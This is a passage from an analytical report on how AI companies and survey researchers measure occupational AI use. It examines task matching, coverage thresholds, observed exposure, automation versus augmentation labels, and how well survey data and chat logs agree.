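Tomlinson and colleagues matched conversations to the 332 intermediate work activities twice, once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action. If someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's goal is to resolve computer problems, while the AI's action is to advise someone on using technology. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

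The distinction helps classify the complaint about the cracked table. The instructions for labelling goals require evidence that the user is trying to help a customer before the model can choose an activity about helping customers. The model can therefore choose such an activity for the shop owner, but not for the customer who wants a firmer complaint.

For each conversation, GPT-4o writes a short description of the goal and another of the action, each with four rewordings. Software ranks the 332 activities by how similar they are to these descriptions. GPT-4o then decides whether each activity matches, 20 at a time, which takes 17 prompts for the goal and another 17 for the action. This is much slower than descending a tree, but one early mistake can't rule out the right answer, and a conversation can match several activities. On average, a conversation matched about three activities for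 the goal and six for the action.

Three of the researchers labelled 195 conversations by hand. On the 100 they had not used to improve the prompts, agreement between people was κ ≈ 0.51, and agreement between people and GPT-4o was κ ≈ 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues argue that many cases have no clear right answer. These results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 86%, because Anthropic's reviewers only had to say whether Claude's label was acceptable, while Microsoft's chose labels independently. If several tasks would fit a conversation, a reviewer might accept any of them but would be less likely to choose the same one unprompted.

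Tomlinson and colleagues then calculate an AI applicability score for each occupation:

score = sum over activities of (covered × completion rate × scope share × weight)

- **Covered** is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise.
- **Completion rate** is the share of the activity's conversations in which a model judged that Copilot completed the user's task.
- **Scope share** is the share in which Copilot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.
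- **Weight** is the activity's importance to the occupation. The weights for each occupation add up to 1.

The weights come from surveys in which workers rated the importance of their tasks from 1 to 5. Each extra point doubles a task's weight, so a task rated 5 counts four times as much as an equally relevant task rated 3.

Suppose an occupation has three activities with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first has a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope share of 0.6, the second has 0.8 and 0.4, and the third is too rare in the logs to count:

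0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0 ≈ 0.37

An occupation's score is the average of two scores, one for goals and one for actions, with physical tasks left out of the second. The result depends heavily on the 0.05% threshold, so a score of 0.37 doesn't mean that AI can do 37% of the job. The score is useful mainly for comparing occupations, because their order changes little when the threshold does.

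Media and communication workers had one of the highest averages, at 0.38, and sales representatives for services had 0.35. Home health aides and nursing assistants had 0.04. Coverage accounts for most of the ranking, but the other two factors change some jobs' positions a lot. Including them moved customer service representatives from 35th place to 7th. It also moved graphic designers, among others, from the top 3% of occupations to the middle, because Copilot was poor at visual design in 2024.

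The scope ratings are a weak basis for such large changes. In some comparisons, the model agreed with human raters no more than expected by chance. Averaging over many conversations reduces random errors, but it would not correct the ratings if the model consistently overrated how much of a customer service job a well-written reply covers.

These data are from January to September 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Counts and colleagues applied the same method to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in early 2026. They again found broad but uneven use across occupations. Their 2025 data suggest a shift from searching for information towards producing content and communicating.

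### Choosing the occupation first

Google's ATLAS matches clusters of conversations instead of single conversations. Iscenko and colleagues sorted 14.7 million interactions into 550,407 clusters, averaging about 27 interactions each. They had already separated work from other uses, and they matched the non-work clusters to a government list of everyday activities, such as household management and travel.

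For each work cluster, a Gemini model chooses one of 34 groups of occupations, then an occupation, then one of that occupation's tasks. Iscenko and colleagues created the 34 groups because the government's categories have more levels, and each level adds a chance of error. They also shuffle the options every time, since language models tend to favour answers in certain positions.

Google's model picks the occupation before the task, so it has to assign the complaint about the table to either a customer service representative or a retail manager. Anthropic's method can instead split the conversation between all the occupations that share the task. Google's approach is better if the summary contains clues about the job, such as specialised software. Without such clues, the choice of occupation is a guess, but the result looks just as precise.

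Matching clusters also takes less computation than matching every conversation, but one mistake assigns the whole cluster to the wrong occupation. Iscenko and colleagues tested the pipeline on synthetic conversations and against human raters, and report that it performed at least as well as human experts. They still consider results for single occupations less certain than those for broad groups.

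Non-routine analytical tasks, which require judgment or creativity, make up 35% of the tasks in O\*NET but 65% of work interactions with Gemini. Manual tasks make up 28% of O\*NET tasks but about 5% of the interactions.

### How much of a job the logs cover

Both Anthropic and Google report coverage, the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in the logs often enough to count. Handa and colleagues required at least 15 conversations from five accounts. Suppose "shop manager" is an occupation with 20 tasks, and the logs contain these conversations about them, from plenty of different accounts:

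| Task | Share of working time | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer customer complaints | 6% | 900 |
| Write product descriptions | 2% | 400 |
| Analyse sales figures | 2% | 60 |
| Plan staff shifts | 1% | 30 |
| Write job adverts | 1% | 18 |
| Six other tasks | 28% in total | 3 to 12 each |
| Nine other tasks | 60% in total | None |

Five of the 20 tasks have at least 15 conversations, so coverage is 25%. But those five tasks take up only 12% of a manager's working time. The analyst's choice of threshold matters even more:

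| Minimum number of conversations | Tasks covered | Coverage | Coverage weighted by working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 15% | 10% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 11 | 55% | 40% |

A larger sample raises coverage, just as a lower threshold does. If the analyst drew ten times as many conversations, the six rarer tasks would each have roughly 30 to 120, and coverage would rise from 25% to 55% even if no shop manager used AI more.

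Wrong matches can also inflate coverage. If Claude matches 500,000 conversations to tasks and 14% of the matches are wrong, that makes 70,000 errors, or three to four per task in O\*NET. These errors won't be spread evenly, so they alone could push some tasks over the minimum of 15.

Tomlinson and colleagues demonstrated the threshold problem using Copilot's logs. They asked what share of US workers have at least half of their work, weighted by importance, represented in the logs. The answer was close to 0% if an activity had to make up at least 1% of use to count, and close to 100% if the threshold was 0.01%. They conclude that usage data alone can't support claims of this kind.

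That is a good reason to be careful with the best-known results from Anthropic and Google:

| Share of an occupation's tasks seen in the logs | Occupations, Anthropic (December 2024) | Occupations, Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | 36% | 30% |
| At least half | 11% | 11% |
| At least three-quarters | 4% | 3% |

The similarity doesn't show that AI use stopped spreading in those 16 months. Google counts a task only if at least 25 people used Gemini for it, but its much larger sample makes that threshold easier to reach. Most of that sample has nothing to do with work. Iscenko and colleagues also cite a later figure from Anthropic, which combined several of its reports and found that 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered. If a task counts once any report has found it, adding reports can't lower this figure.

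Measured coverage also depends on whether one counts occupations or workers. The 30% of occupations in Google's data employ between 44% and 50% of US workers. Handa and colleagues found that 57% of occupations had at least a tenth of their tasks covered, and compared this with an earlier prediction that 80% of workers could have a tenth of their tasks affected. Because the first figure counts occupations and the second counts workers, the real gap may be smaller than it looks.

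In Google's study, Iscenko and colleagues observed AI use in 68% of occupations, which employ 88% of US workers. An occupation counted if at least 50 people anywhere in the world used Gemini for its tasks, even if it employs millions, so the share of workers who use AI could be far below 88%. Among the occupations with at least one covered task, the median coverage was 21%.

The studies also differ on how AI use relates to pay. In Google's data, AI use was over 2.5% more intensive in occupations with 1% higher median earnings. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft found only a weak correlation of 0.13 between AI applicability and wages. Much of this difference probably comes from what each study counts. Google measures how much people use AI, so heavy use in well-paid jobs has a large effect. Microsoft gives an activity no extra credit for coverage once its share of use passes 0.05%, and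 it weights occupations by employment, which gives large, low-paid sales and office occupations more influence. Without the employment weights, the correlation is 0.17 for users' goals and 0.32 for the AI's actions.

### Whether the user has that job

None of these matches shows what the user does for a living. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) tested how often the matched task falls outside the user's job. It used over 800,000 work messages from people who had stated their role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business. It matched each message to a detailed work activity and compared that activity with those that O\*NET links to the user's job.

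Most messages (61.5%) were generic, meaning they concerned work common to most of the occupations, such as writing emails. Another 21.8% matched the user's own occupation, and 16.8% matched a different one. Of the occupation-specific messages, then, 43.5% matched the wrong occupation. That share was 77% for people in customer experience and 75% for designers.

Chin and Richmond interpret this as workers taking on other people's tasks with AI's help, which is plausible for a designer who writes a script. But some of the crossing between occupations may come from gaps in O\*NET or in the matching. Calculating financial data counts as finance work, for example, although salespeople have presumably always done some of it. Either way, a message about debugging is weak evidence that a programmer sent it, and a message about a routine email is almost no evidence of any particular job.

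People who aren't working cause a similar problem. After Handa and colleagues screened out conversations irrelevant to any occupation, 23% of the rest were not for work, and coursework made up 5% to 10%. They kept these because the conversations still matched occupational tasks. For example, someone planning their own diet counts towards dietitians, and someone planning a holiday counts towards travel agents. This is reasonable for studying what AI can do but misleading for studying who uses it at work, especially in occupations whose expertise the public often wants.

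Google first removes non-work conversations, including those about study and job applications, so its results depend on how well it does this. If its classifier wrongly labelled 2% of non-work conversations as work, roughly one in eight "work" conversations would be a mistake, because only 14% of conversational use is for work. These mistakes would probably be concentrated where amateurs and professionals ask the same questions. Iscenko and colleagues found over ten thousand conversations about testing vehicle parts, rewiring and checking for wear. They take these as evidence that mechanics use AI on the job, but some of the users may have been fixing their own cars.

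O\*NET is another source of error. It describes American jobs, and it changes more slowly than work does. If people start spending their days supervising AI agents and O\*NET has no such task, a model that must choose an existing task will assign those conversations to an older one, such as software testing. The results will then show more AI use in an existing job and miss the new one. Revisions to O\*NET can also mislead, because adding or deleting tasks changes an occupation's coverage even if nobody changes how they work.

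### Observed exposure

Coverage counts a task the same whether AI does it alone or only helps. To address this, *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, introduced a measure called observed exposure. It measures how much of an occupation's work people already do with AI, and gives more weight to uses in which AI does the task with little human involvement.

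The calculation has four steps:

1. Keep only the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed (E1 or E2).
2. Count a task as covered if Claude's logs, including API traffic, contain enough work-related use of it.
3. Give a covered task full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if people work on it together with Claude.
4. Average the results across the occupation, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

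In simplified form:

observed exposure = sum over covered tasks of (share of working time × weight for automation)

Suppose shops have automated their replies to complaints through the API, while managers do the other four covered tasks together with Claude, and all five tasks pass the first two steps. The manager's observed exposure is then:

6% × 1 + 6% × 0.5 = 9%

Coverage calculated from the same logs falls from 25% to 9%. The half weight is the researchers' judgment, not a measurement. The result would be 6% if tasks done together with Claude were given no weight, and 12% if they were given full weight.

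Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers had an observed exposure of 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had zero observed exposure because their tasks were too rare in the logs. Across all computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure was 33%, while theoretical exposure was 94%.

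Part of that gap is real. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as a task that a language model could speed up, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The method also widens the gap, because a task done together with Claude can contribute at most half of its working time, and Anthropic can't see work done with other companies' models. The programmers' 75% may instead be too high, because some of the coding that counts towards it may come from designers, students and hobbyists.

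The theoretical ratings are also from 2023. They barely limit observed exposure, since tasks rated as impossible to speed up accounted for only 3% of Claude use. But Anthropic uses them as the ceiling with which it compares observed exposure. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) rates the tasks again for a 2026 chatbot that can make plans, use a web browser and work in office software. If these ratings raise the ceiling, the gap between theoretical and observed exposure will widen even if AI use does not fall.

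In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS combined three theoretical measures with Anthropic's observed exposure and Microsoft's applicability score. It used only each occupation's rank on each measure, which avoids relying on absolute numbers that change with the threshold.

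Anthropic presents observed exposure as a measure of "displacement risk". BLS warns that exposure does not imply job loss, and that the two usage measures do not directly show whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job. Combining the two measures reduces errors that affect only one company's data, but it can't remove errors that both share, such as counting a car owner's question as a mechanic's work.

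## Telling automation from assistance

Observed exposure weights automated use of Claude twice as heavily as use in which a person and Claude work together, so each conversation's label affects how exposed a job appears. Anthropic has Claude assign each conversation to one of five patterns, then groups the patterns into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user asks Claude to do a task and adds little or no further input. In augmentation, the user learns something, develops the result with Claude, or gets feedback on their own work.

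The table gives an invented example of each pattern. The last column shows how OpenAI's intent prompt, which sorts single messages into Asking, Doing and Expressing, would probably label the furniture shop owner's messages.

| Pattern | Anthropic's group | Example | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | She pastes in a customer's email and asks for a reply. Claude writes one and she leaves. | Doing |
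| Feedback loop | Automation | She asks for a spreadsheet formula, tries it and pastes back the error message. Claude corrects the formula and she reports the next error. | Doing |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | She asks for a product description, objects to the formal tone, adds a detail about the wood and asks for a new opening. | Doing |
| Learning | Augmentation | She asks who is liable when a courier damages a table, then asks why. | Asking |
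| Validation | Augmentation | She pastes in a refund policy she has written and asks whether it contradicts itself. Claude points out a gap. | Asking |

The hardest distinction is between a feedback loop and task iteration, because the user returns several times in both. Handa and colleagues originally used "feedback loop" for conversations in which the user mostly relays results from elsewhere, such as error messages. But Anthropic's June 2026 report illustrates the pattern with "edit this email…make it more casual", which sounds more like task iteration. The shop owner's conversation, in which she asked for a shorter reply about the cracked table, could therefore have gone into either group. Anthropic's observed exposure measure gives the use full or half weight depending on that classification.

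### Why Doing is not automation

OpenAI's categories describe what the user wants from a message, while Anthropic's describe how the user and the model divide the work. The shop owner's conversation about the product description counts as augmentation under Anthropic's categories because she kept shaping the text. Each of her requests counts as Doing under OpenAI's categories because she wanted the model to produce something.

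The share of conversations counted as automation can differ greatly from the share counted as Doing. businessdatasolutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an outside summary, reports that among people who had joined Claude less than six months before the February 2026 sample, 38.1% of conversations were directive, 11.7% were feedback loops and 24.5% were task iteration. Anthropic would count the first two patterns, 49.8% of conversations, as automation. If all three patterns consisted of requests for output, 74.3% would be Doing.

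Expressing has no equivalent among the five patterns. If the shop owner types "thanks, that's a relief" after getting her reply, OpenAI can label that message Expressing, while Anthropic treats it as part of a conversation about a customer's email.

In OpenAI's 2025 study, about 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. The 40% is only coincidentally close to Anthropic's automation shares for chat.

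### The published shares

Handa and colleagues reported in February 2025 that 43% of conversations on Claude.ai were automation and 57% augmentation. Anthropic later gave 41% and 56% for the same period. The later figures leave 3% of conversations in neither group, which probably explains the difference.

| Sample | Automation in chat | Augmentation in chat | Directive in chat | Automation in the API |
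|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% | Not yet studied |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% | Still the majority |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | 38% for newer users, 29% for others | "Decreased sharply" |

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation in chat for the only time in the series. Anthropic suggested that people were delegating more because the models had improved and users had become more familiar with them. Three months later, half the rise had disappeared, even though the models had not got worse. Anthropic then concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of the trend. Over the whole period, the automation share in chat rose by only three percentage points.

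Anthropic first published API figures in September 2025, when 77% of business uses were automated. This is unsurprising, because when a program sends a customer's complaint to Claude and forwards the reply, nobody is there to ask for changes. By February 2026, Anthropic reported a sharp fall in API automation but only a slight rise in augmentation. If both descriptions are right, a growing share of API records must have fitted neither group.

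Claude Code is the most likely cause of the fall in automation. Its traffic had grown to a large share of the API sample, where each of its many small calls gets its own label. A call that only reads a file or runs a test contains little evidence of how a person and Claude are working together. Anthropic uses the growth of Claude Code to explain changes in the mix of API tasks, but does not say whether it also caused the fall in automation.

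The fall doesn't mean businesses were bringing people back into their automated workflows. Two groups of API uses at least doubled their share of traffic between November and February: sales outreach, such as drafting cold emails, and market operations, such as monitoring positions and proposing investments. Anthropic still described API workflows as far more likely than chat to be directive.

### When the total changes but nobody does

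The share of API requests labelled as automation could fall without any change in behaviour. In an invented example, business software sends 800 requests in each of two periods, and 90% of them are labelled as automation. Coding agents send 200 requests in the first period and 1,200 in the second, and 25% of theirs get that label in both periods.

| Source | Automated requests, first period | Automated requests, second period |
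|---|---|---|
| Business software | 720 of 800 (90%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Coding agents | 50 of 200 (25%) | 300 of 1,200 (25%) |
| Total | 770 of 1,000 (77%) | 1,020 of 2,000 (51%) |

The automated share falls by 26 percentage points, although neither group has changed and the number of automated requests has risen by about a third. An analyst can find this out by splitting the change in the total into two parts:

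change in total = sum over groups of (change in group's share × old automation rate) + sum over groups of (new share × change in automation rate)

The first part is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changed behaviour within the groups. In the example, the second part is zero.

The same thing can happen in chat when new users join. In February 2026, automation made up 49.8% of newer users' conversations and 41.5% of everyone else's. If newer users' share of conversations doubled from 30% to 60%, automation's overall share would rise from 44.0% to 46.5%. But Anthropic's overall figure fell by a percentage point between November and February, while casual users were joining. If enough of them joined to affect the figure, something else must have offset their effect.

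The slight rise in augmentation may partly reflect a change in the mix of tasks. Anthropic attributed the rise to validation and learning, and it also saw more simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather. If Claude labelled some of these questions as learning, part of the rise came from people looking up simple facts, which is unrelated to how workers were using AI.

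Automation also varies with other characteristics of users. Anthropic found that people in lower-income countries used Claude in more automated ways, even after adjusting for their tasks. Among survey respondents, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after adjusting for occupation. If either group grew faster than other users, the overall automation share could change without anyone changing their habits.

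Changes to a chatbot can alter how the same person uses it. Between August and November 2025, Claude gained file creation, memory across conversations, and customised instructions called Skills. Anthropic thinks these may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Programmers also moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, so their work no longer appeared in the chat figures.

Finally, replacing the labelling model can produce a false trend, as can changing the task categories used to adjust for the mix of tasks. According to businessdatasolutions, Anthropic used the 2019 version of the O\*NET occupation codes in February 2026 and the 2010 version before that. Analysts therefore have to convert one version to the other before comparing the same tasks over time.

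These complications also affect claims about experience. In 2025, Anthropic suggested that more sophisticated users would automate more, but in February 2026 it found that longer-standing users were less directive. People may learn to collaborate, or early adopters may always have worked that way. PPC Land notes that this was the Index's first systematic analysis of how long people had used Claude, so the published data cannot show whether the same pattern held in August.

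### Why agents are hard to classify

The five patterns were easiest to apply when a conversation was roughly one piece of work. Suppose the shop owner types one request for a refund form on her website, and Claude Code reads files, writes code, runs tests and fixes its own mistakes. Taken alone, that session is directive. If she looks at the form the next morning and asks for changes, the two sessions together look like task iteration.

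The number of prompts is a poor guide to how much a person contributes. A single request could be "add a refund form" or three pages of rules about who qualifies for a refund and when. Both are directive, but the person who writes the rules has made most of the important decisions.

Anthropic responded in June 2026 by adding a measure of what Claude produces. A classifier sorts each chat or Cowork conversation by its main output, which Anthropic calls an artifact, into more than 30 categories. An artifact can be an explanation in the chat window as well as a separate document or app. The classifier found one in 93% of conversations. The most common were:

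- explanations, at 17%;
- documents and reports, at 15%;
- guidance, at 11%.

Artifacts make it easier to see what people take away from Claude, but the same kind of artifact can serve different purposes. Of the translations, 42% were for work and 44% were for personal use. Documents and reports made up 20% of outputs in work conversations and 21% in coursework conversations, so an analyst who counted reports as a sign of office automation would also count students' assignments.

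### How much Claude decides

Anthropic separately rates Claude's autonomy, or how much freedom it has to make decisions, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations, translations and answers to questions had the lowest ratings. Apps, websites, games and presentations had some of the highest, because making them requires choosing among many possible designs.

This scale can conflict with the automation label. Anthropic gives "Translate this document" as an example of a directive request, which counts as automation, yet translation is among the outputs with the least autonomy. The user hands over all the work, but the original text largely determines the result. A user who spends an hour developing a game with Claude may leave Claude hundreds of decisions about rules and graphics, even though the conversation counts as augmentation.

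Average autonomy and the automation share also move separately. Between November 2025 and February 2026, average autonomy on Claude.ai rose slightly, from 3.38 to 3.41, while the automation share fell slightly. Average autonomy was nearly the same for newer users (3.42) and longer-standing users (3.40), even though their directive shares differed by almost nine percentage points. Anyone who reports that people are "delegating more" therefore has to specify whether people are handing over more tasks or more decisions.

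Autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared. The gap averaged 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more when making the same kind of output. The rest came from differences in what they made. The automation series should be broken down in the same way, to separate changes in how much people delegate from changes in what they make.

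The clearest case is blog posts and articles, which took a median of 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic says the requests were similar. Claude Code sessions used the more capable Opus models far more often (54% against 10%), but this can't explain the whole gap in autonomy, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model. The product seems to matter, although people who choose to write articles in a coding tool may already have been more willing to delegate.

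### Who decides what in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) replaces the single label with two measures of who makes the decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a classifier lists the meaningful decisions and divides them into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change and what code to write). The classifier then attributes each one to the user or to Claude.

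On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Most sessions therefore mixed the two groups in the older scheme, with users directing the work and Claude carrying it out. Keeping the two shares separate matters because a combined share would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a user with these average shares would make 15 of the 50, or 30%. If the classifier divided the same execution work into only 10 decisions, the user would make 9 of 20, or 45%.

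A typical session had about four turns. For each prompt, Claude took about 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 8 when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about the task got Claude to do more per prompt. A typical prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output when the user appeared to be a novice, and 12 actions and 3,200 words when the user appeared to be an expert. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, this compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with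 140% and more than 400% before adjustment.

Even the smaller effect complicates the usual interpretation of automation. Long chains of actions after one prompt were more common when the person understood the problem well, even though such chains can make the person seem unimportant. However, the classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely users framed their instructions, and precise instructions may also let Claude work longer without stopping, so the measures of expertise and chain length are not entirely independent.

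Anthropic checked some of its labels against automatic records. Over 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. No automatic record shows who made a decision, and Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

The sample also leaves out non-interactive use, in which software starts Claude Code without a person taking part. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and it probably includes the most automated work. The 70% and 20% therefore describe only how people divide work with the agent when they are present, not how much of all programming with Claude Code still involves a person.

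### Whose work it was

All these measures compare the user with the model. Displacement also depends on the person who would otherwise have done the work, and that person does not appear in the log.

If the shop owner has Claude translate her whole catalogue into Polish with one request, the conversation is directive. But if she would never have paid a translator, no translator has lost work, and the shop can now sell to more people. If she spends 13 rounds with Claude writing the kind of article she used to commission from a freelancer, the conversation is augmentation, but the freelancer has lost that work. Learning and validation conversations can also take work from people when they replace a consultation with a lawyer or a paid proofreader.

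Anthropic's survey of Claude users suggests that both situations are common. In it, 82% of respondents reported gains in the scope of their work, and 27% reported savings on services they would otherwise have had to buy. These answers are self-reported and concern AI use in general, so they do not show which patterns went with new work and which replaced a purchase.

Treating a user's continued involvement as evidence that jobs are safe is also risky. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic argues that this looks more like augmentation than displacement, because users contributed more when Claude did. That reasonably describes the user's own work, but a marketing manager who spends an afternoon refining a campaign with Claude may previously have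 done that work with a junior colleague, whose job could be at risk.

A lack of follow-up messages is ambiguous too. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. After the rest, they might have accepted the answer, abandoned it or tested it in the laboratory.

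A researcher could learn more by surveying a sample of users soon after a conversation and asking who would have done the task without AI. Answers could include the user, a colleague, an outside supplier or nobody. Comparing the answers across the five patterns would show whether automation replaces other people's work more often than augmentation does.

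## Checking the logs against surveys and outside studies

Every figure that a company publishes from its logs depends on that company's users, categories and classifier. A survey of workers depends on none of these, so if the two agreed, readers could trust both more. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison so far and finds very little agreement about how AI use divides among tasks.

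### What workers report

Bick and colleagues used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 with about 5,000 respondents per round. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, each worker named their occupation and saw its ten most important work activities from O\*NET. Workers ticked the activities they performed, and those who used generative AI then ticked the ones they regularly used it for. Workers performed 4.7 of the ten activities on average. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

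The researchers grouped the answers into O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities and calculated each activity's share of all reported AI use. They compared these shares with three sets of logs: OpenAI's data released in February 2026, Anthropic's from March 2025 and Microsoft's Copilot data from 2024. One of the researchers, David Deming, had also worked on OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT.

| Sources compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
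|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares from two sources rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is how much of the variation in one source the other can account for. For the survey and OpenAI, whose correlation is 0.11, that is about 1%.

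A few very large values can dominate an ordinary correlation. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the shares and not their size, is much higher in every row. So the survey and the logs rank the activities in a moderately similar order, but their shares for each activity hardly match. The companies' logs also differ from each other, so the survey can't be the only cause of the mismatch.

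### Why the survey and the logs disagree

Much of the gap comes from a few broad labels. OpenAI's classifier assigned 15.1% of messages to "Edit written materials or documents", an activity that made up only 0.1% of AI use in the survey. This activity accounts for half of the total squared difference between the two sources. In O\*NET, only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that includes it, because most jobs involve editing as part of something else, such as preparing a report. Without information about the user's job, a classifier can't identify the purpose of the editing.

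An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a classifier labels as "editing" half the messages about each of the first four activities below.

| Activity | Share in the survey | Share in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare reports | 30% | 15% |
| Draft legal documents | 25% | 12.5% |
| Write up research | 20% | 10% |
| Write marketing plans | 15% | 7.5% |
| Edit documents | 10% | 55% |

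The correlation between the columns is −0.6, even though both describe the same use of AI. Without the last row, it would be exactly 1.

Labels explain a good part of the disagreement with the survey, but not all of it. Grouping the activities more broadly should remove any disagreement caused by labels. When Bick and colleagues combined the 332 activities into 37, the correlation with the survey rose to 0.54 for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only to 0.21 for Microsoft.

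The survey's design adds to the gap. Workers could choose only from ten activities listed for their own occupation, so someone whose list didn't include editing couldn't report using AI for it. The survey's 0.1% is therefore no better than OpenAI's 15.1% as an estimate of how much people edit with AI. In earlier rounds, the researchers asked about basic activities instead, and writing was the most common use of AI, as it was in OpenAI's logs. This suggests that the two sources often record the same behaviour under different names.

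Surveys and logs also count different things. Bick and colleagues express the number of chats about a task as a product:

chats = workers who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats per user

The survey measures how many workers do a task and what share of them use AI for it, but not how many messages they send. Suppose 100 workers do each of two tasks, and half of them use AI for each. If one task takes each user one message a week and the other takes 20 messages every working day, the survey gives the tasks equal shares, while the second appears 100 times as often in the logs. Both sources are correct, so better classifiers wouldn't reduce the difference.

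The mix of occupations in chatbot logs also differs from that of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compared the occupations matched to AI conversations with US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer products and 52% of its enterprise use, but 3.4% of jobs. Food preparation accounted for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs. Reweighting the data to match employment shrank the estimated relationship between AI exposure and employment by 42% with Copilot's data and by 93% with Anthropic's.

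Yin and Ogut attribute this to who uses each platform, but they infer users' occupations from the tasks in their chats. A platform's users could therefore look unusual partly because ordinary users bring it tasks from occupations other than their own.

Faulty recall is a weaker explanation. The share of workers using AI for each activity was fairly stable between survey rounds, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76. Random mistakes large enough to produce those correlations would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75), far above 0.11. Mistakes that everyone repeats are harder to rule out. Workers may not think of automatic writing suggestions as generative AI, for example, and Bick and colleagues treat their adoption figures as a lower bound for this reason.

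Finally, the survey leaves out any task beyond an occupation's top ten, and the OpenAI and Anthropic data leave out employer accounts. Bick and colleagues could not measure how much each of these differences contributes. They conclude that matching chats to tasks, which is how Anthropic calculates observed exposure, is likely to give inaccurate estimates of AI use by occupation.

The survey also measures how many people do a task without AI, which logs cannot show. More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about 15% had rates above 70%, and no task reached 70%. Occupation rates ranged from 5.3% for animal caretakers to 87.3% for computer and information research scientists, with receptionists at 7.6%. The same number of chats about a task could come from a few heavy users or from nearly everyone who does it, and the difference would matter to an employer deciding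 how many people to hire.

### Linking users' answers to their chats

Anthropic could avoid comparing different people by surveying its own users. It launched a survey in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 respondents to a sample of their Claude sessions from mid-May to early June. It had respondents estimate how many of their tasks at work AI could already complete without help, with five answers ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all", and calls the result reported exposure.

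Occupations with higher observed exposure, which is measured from logs, also had higher reported exposure in the survey. But reported exposure was systematically higher than observed exposure. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the survey reached heavier users, and because not everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks. It concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for".

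That doesn't follow, because the question was about what AI could do, not what respondents used it for. An accountant might believe AI could do most of her work and still use it only once a week. She would also be judging AI in general, while observed exposure covers only Claude and gives half weight to tasks that people do with it. The positive relationship is some evidence that observed exposure ranks occupations sensibly, but the gap doesn't show how much use the logs miss.

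The average also depends on who answered. Anthropic invited a random sample of users but excluded infrequent ones, and those who responded may differ from those who didn't. People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. Respondents in high-income countries also put it about 10 points lower than respondents elsewhere.

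Respondents' occupations provide a rare check on task matching. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 30% of respondents, which roughly matches their share of Claude use. Managers, however, were 23% of respondents, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing. Inferring jobs from tasks would therefore miss most of the managers.

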